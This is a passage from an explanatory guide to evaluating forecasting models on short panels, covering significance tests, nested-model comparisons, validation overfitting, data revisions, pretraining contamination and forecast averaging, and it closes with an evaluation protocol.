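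If the average gain and its spread stayed the same, the gain would become significant after about 77 forecasts. Even if the factor model's true advantage were 10%, a test on 24 forecasts would detect it only about one time in five.

The forecaster can use all six regions by averaging their loss differences for each month and testing the 24 averages. If every region shows the same gain and the loss differences have a correlation of 0.25 across regions, the statistic rises to 1.79. Treating the 144 forecasts as independent would overstate the statistic at about 2.7.

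In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts to see how much their mean squared errors would differ by chance. The table converts his 5% significance thresholds into the reduction in RMSFE that a model must show, assuming errors are uncorrelated from month to month.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
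|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 16% | 11% | 8% | 6% |

These thresholds are one-sided, so they are a little easier to pass than the one in the example. Few of the gains reported in the previous section would pass them with 20 forecasts.

Whether a result is significant can depend on the variance estimate. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original test statistic was 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant. Four tests that allow more fully for uncertainty about the variance found no significant difference, and Shin and Schor recommend trusting those four tests when the results conflict.

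### Twelve months ahead

For the 13 twelve-month-ahead forecasts, the correction factor is 0.11, so it removes almost nine-tenths of the statistic. The variance estimate is worse still. Because deviations from an average sum to zero, the formula in step 3 reduces to

ω̂² = −(2/13)(d₁ − d̄)(d₁₃ − d̄)

The estimated variance depends only on the first and last loss differences. If both are above average, or both below, the variance is negative and the statistic cannot be computed.

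Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found negative variance estimates in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts six steps ahead, and in over 40% with eight forecasts. They recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone that estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the loss differences, so the estimate cannot be negative. With 13 forecasts, the test's critical value is 2.78. Two years of outcomes are still too few for any test to rank models at this horizon.

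Which model is better may also change over time. If a factor model is more accurate until a competitor enters the market but less accurate afterwards, the shift inflates the estimated variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test can then miss real differences in average accuracy.

### When one model contains the other

An AR(1) is a VARX in which all the other coefficients are zero. When those coefficients really are zero, the two models would make identical errors if their coefficients were known exactly. The average loss difference and its variance then both shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and the test statistic no longer follows a normal distribution, as Clark and McCracken (2009) explain in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*.

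Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, test whether the extra predictors have any effect at all. If they have none, estimation error should give the larger model the larger squared error. Their adjustment allows for this by adding back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

adjusted difference = e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²

where 1 is the small model, 2 is the large one, and f is a forecast. Suppose the AR(1) forecasts growth of 0.7, the VARX forecasts 1.1, and the outcome is 0.8. The plain loss difference is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, in favour of the AR(1). The adjusted one is −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08, in favour of the VARX. A VARX can therefore pass this test with a higher RMSFE than the AR(1).

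Such a result means that the other regions contain useful information, but not that 60 months of data are enough to use it. Clark and McCracken test whether the larger model forecasts better when its coefficients have to be estimated. They calculate how large the extra coefficients would have to be for the two models to forecast equally well, then use a bootstrap to find how much the test statistic varies when the coefficients are that size. For the VARX(1, 1) and the 24 one-month forecasts, their approximation implies that the models forecast equally well when the extra predictors explain about 16% of the variance that the AR(1) leaves unexplained. This figure is probably too low for such a short panel, since Sawyer's formula gives 28% at the first forecast origin and 16% only at the last.

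In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold objects to using his test to compare models, because he designed it to compare forecasts. He argues that simpler and more convincing methods exist for comparing models on the full sample. This matters here because a full-sample criterion uses all 60 months, while a rolling test uses 24 errors. But the AIC failed badly on long VARXs, so the criterion must account for short samples, as the AICc and Sₚ do. It makes sense to calculate one of these alongside the rolling test, and to be suspicious of a large model that does well on only the criterion or only the test.

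### Choosing settings on a few months

Choosing a prior's tightness or the number of factors by the errors on a few held-out months overfits these settings to those months, just as coefficients can be overfitted to a short record.

Suppose ten settings are all as accurate as the AR(1), and the forecaster compares them over 12 validation months. With the error correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, chance typically moves each setting's average loss difference by about 0.25. If the ten results have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the best will appear, on average, to have an RMSFE 10% below the AR(1)'s. This apparent gain is due entirely to chance, yet it is as large as the gain in the worked example. Validation results can mislead in much longer samples too. Of Chen and Wang's 192 transformer configurations, the one that did best in validation was not the most accurate afterwards.

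One remedy is to test the selection procedure along with the model. At month 48, the forecaster picks the setting with the lowest errors over months 37 to 48 and uses it to forecast month 49. At month 49, the forecaster picks again using months 37 to 49, and so on. The errors of the 12 resulting forecasts include the effect of bad choices, which a single choice made with hindsight would hide. However, only 12 forecasts remain for the comparison with other models.

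Fixing the settings in advance keeps all 24 months of errors. In the Bayesian VARs that generated MACROCAST's training panels, Carriero and colleagues fixed the overall tightness at 0.10 and the extra shrinkage of cross lags at 0.50. For the VAR with all 126 series, they used 0.05 and 0.30. Values near 0.10 and 0.50 are a reasonable start for six regions. A roughly correct tightness is good enough, and 12 months of errors cannot identify the best one.

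Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a test with different estimation windows can amount to data snooping, or searching the same data until something looks significant. Moving the first forecast origin from month 36 to month 40 because the results look better has the same effect.

The forecaster should report every model tried, because readers can't correct for the number of models without knowing it. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by that number. With ten models and 24 forecasts, this raises the critical t-value from 2.07 to 3.10.

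### Revised data

Revised data can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because they include figures that did not exist at the forecast origin. Carriero and colleagues cite an estimate that revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annualised rate.

The size of data revisions varies by series. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) found that US agencies revised each monthly payroll figure about 13 times on average. Revisions to annual payroll growth had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, against 0.1 for consumer price inflation. The paper then forecast inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models, once using the figures available at the time and once using revised ones. The differences in accuracy were small and almost never significant. But agencies barely revise inflation figures, so this result is weak evidence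 about forecasts of employment or output.

Ahmed, whose state-space model of revisions came up earlier, also proposes a stricter test with these rules:

- Score every forecast against two outcomes, the figure first published and the figure in force 180 days later, and treat neither as the final truth.
- Rebuild the inputs for each forecast from the vintage available on that date, and use an outcome for training only once it has been published. For the 180-day figure, this withholds the latest six months of outcomes at every origin, which is expensive in a 60-month panel.
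- Calculate each growth rate from two figures in the same vintage. Suppose an index rises from 110 to 110.3, but the agency has meanwhile rescaled the series and now publishes the second value as 101.5. Mixing the two files turns growth of 0.3% into a fall of 7.7%.
- Choose lags, penalties and transformations on an earlier period, then freeze them before the test months.

In one of his simulations, Ahmed gave an autoregression the later revisions of its input data. Its average absolute error fell by 10% for the 180-day figure but rose by 20% for the first-published figure, so revised data can make a model look worse as well as better. Adding the revision history to a linear model as extra predictors raised its average error for the 180-day figure by 22% across five simulated datasets. An autoregression with fewer predictors did better, as the error-inflation formula suggests it would with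 so little data.

In the running example, the interest rate and the fuel price need no vintages, because markets set them and nobody revises them. Sales figures may change as late reports and returns arrive, so the company should save a dated copy of its file every month. It cannot reconstruct old versions later.

### Pretrained models that have seen the test months

Test data can leak through a pretrained network's weights even if the evaluation uses the right data vintages. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) documents cases in which overlap between training and test data improved test scores by more than 50%. It also identifies an hourly traffic dataset that TimesFM's developers seem to have used for both training and evaluation.

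The effect of pretraining contamination can be much smaller. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, checked Chronos's training files value by value and compared its forecasts for US rain gauges in those files with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not. After they adjusted for how hard each record was to forecast, any advantage on the gauges Chronos had seen was at most about 5% to 6% of its forecasting loss.

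A second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They planted copies of series in the training data of six models and continued training them. Depending on the model, it took 8 to 80 repetitions to noticeably improve forecasts of a planted series, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training covered each day of the rain records only about once. Famous economic series may differ, since US unemployment appears in many public collections, so a network could have seen it many times. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a small transformer on related series from the same period changed its errors by about 12% on average.

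The safest test uses only months after the network's training data ends, but those months may be easier or harder to forecast than earlier ones. The newest rainfall records were easier to forecast, and the difference was about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure. A forecaster should therefore compare all the models on the same recent months rather than compare a network's recent scores with its old ones.

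A young product's sales are probably not in any public dataset, so the network is unlikely to have memorised them. It may still have been trained on national retail sales or fuel prices for the same months. If the panel ends in late 2026 and the network was released that August, only the last few months are certain to be absent from its training data.

### Averaging the forecasts

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several models is best can average their forecasts, which partly cancels the errors that the models do not share.

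Suppose the AR(1) has a mean squared error of 1.00, a factor model has 0.90, and the covariance between their errors is 0.75. The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of (1.00 + 0.90 + 2 × 0.75)/4 = 0.85, which is lower than either model's.

Unequal weights could do slightly better. The best weight on the factor model is

(1.00 − 0.75) / (1.00 + 0.90 − 2 × 0.75) = 0.625

which lowers the error to 0.844. But the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. With 24 past forecasts, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.30, so a weight of 0.3 or 0.9 would be unremarkable. The table shows the expected mean squared errors.

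| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| AR(1) alone | 1.00 |
| Factor model alone | 0.90 |
| Simple average | 0.85 |
| Best possible weights | 0.84 |
| Weights estimated from 24 forecasts | 0.88 |
| Weights estimated from 12 forecasts | 0.91 |

With 12 past forecasts, the estimated weights do worse than the factor model alone. They would need about 135 past forecasts to beat the simple average.

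Real data show the same pattern. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that equal weights often beat more complicated schemes, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson found in 2004 that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) shows that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

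A test can rarely show which model is best in a short panel. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains that when two combinations weight the same models differently, the variability of the models' own forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights.

A very bad model can spoil the simple average. If the second model were an overfitted VARX with a mean squared error of 2.00, and the covariance were 1.00, the average would have a mean squared error of 1.25, worse than the AR(1) alone. The forecaster should therefore exclude models with too many coefficients for the sample before looking at any results.

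### A protocol for a 60-month panel

For the running example, I would do the following:

1. Run the last-value forecast, an AR(1) and exponential smoothing for every region, plus the seasonal last-value forecast if the data are seasonal. The AR(1) is the benchmark for relative RMSFE.
2. Add a regression on one factor and a VARX(2, 1) with a Minnesota prior, and a zero-shot pretrained forecaster if its licence allows.
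3. Write down the settings before making any forecast. These are the transformations, the treatment of seasonality, the lags, the prior's tightness, the first origin at month 36, an expanding window, and the way to forecast the drivers. Estimate seasonal patterns and standard deviations afresh at each origin.
4. Make the simple average of the AR(1), exponential smoothing, the factor regression and the Bayesian VARX the default forecast. Replace it with a single model only if that model is clearly better in most regions and there is an economic reason to expect this.
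5. Treat one-month and three-month results as the main evidence. Give the twelve-month results, but do not choose a model by them.
6. Report the number of forecasts at each horizon, each region's relative RMSFE, and the corrected Diebold–Mariano statistic for the six regions together. Show the one-month results again without the month that has the largest errors, since one month in 24 can reverse a ranking.
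7. List every model and setting tried, including those that failed. Give the date of the data file, and the version and training cutoff of any pretrained model. If the cutoff is unknown, say so.
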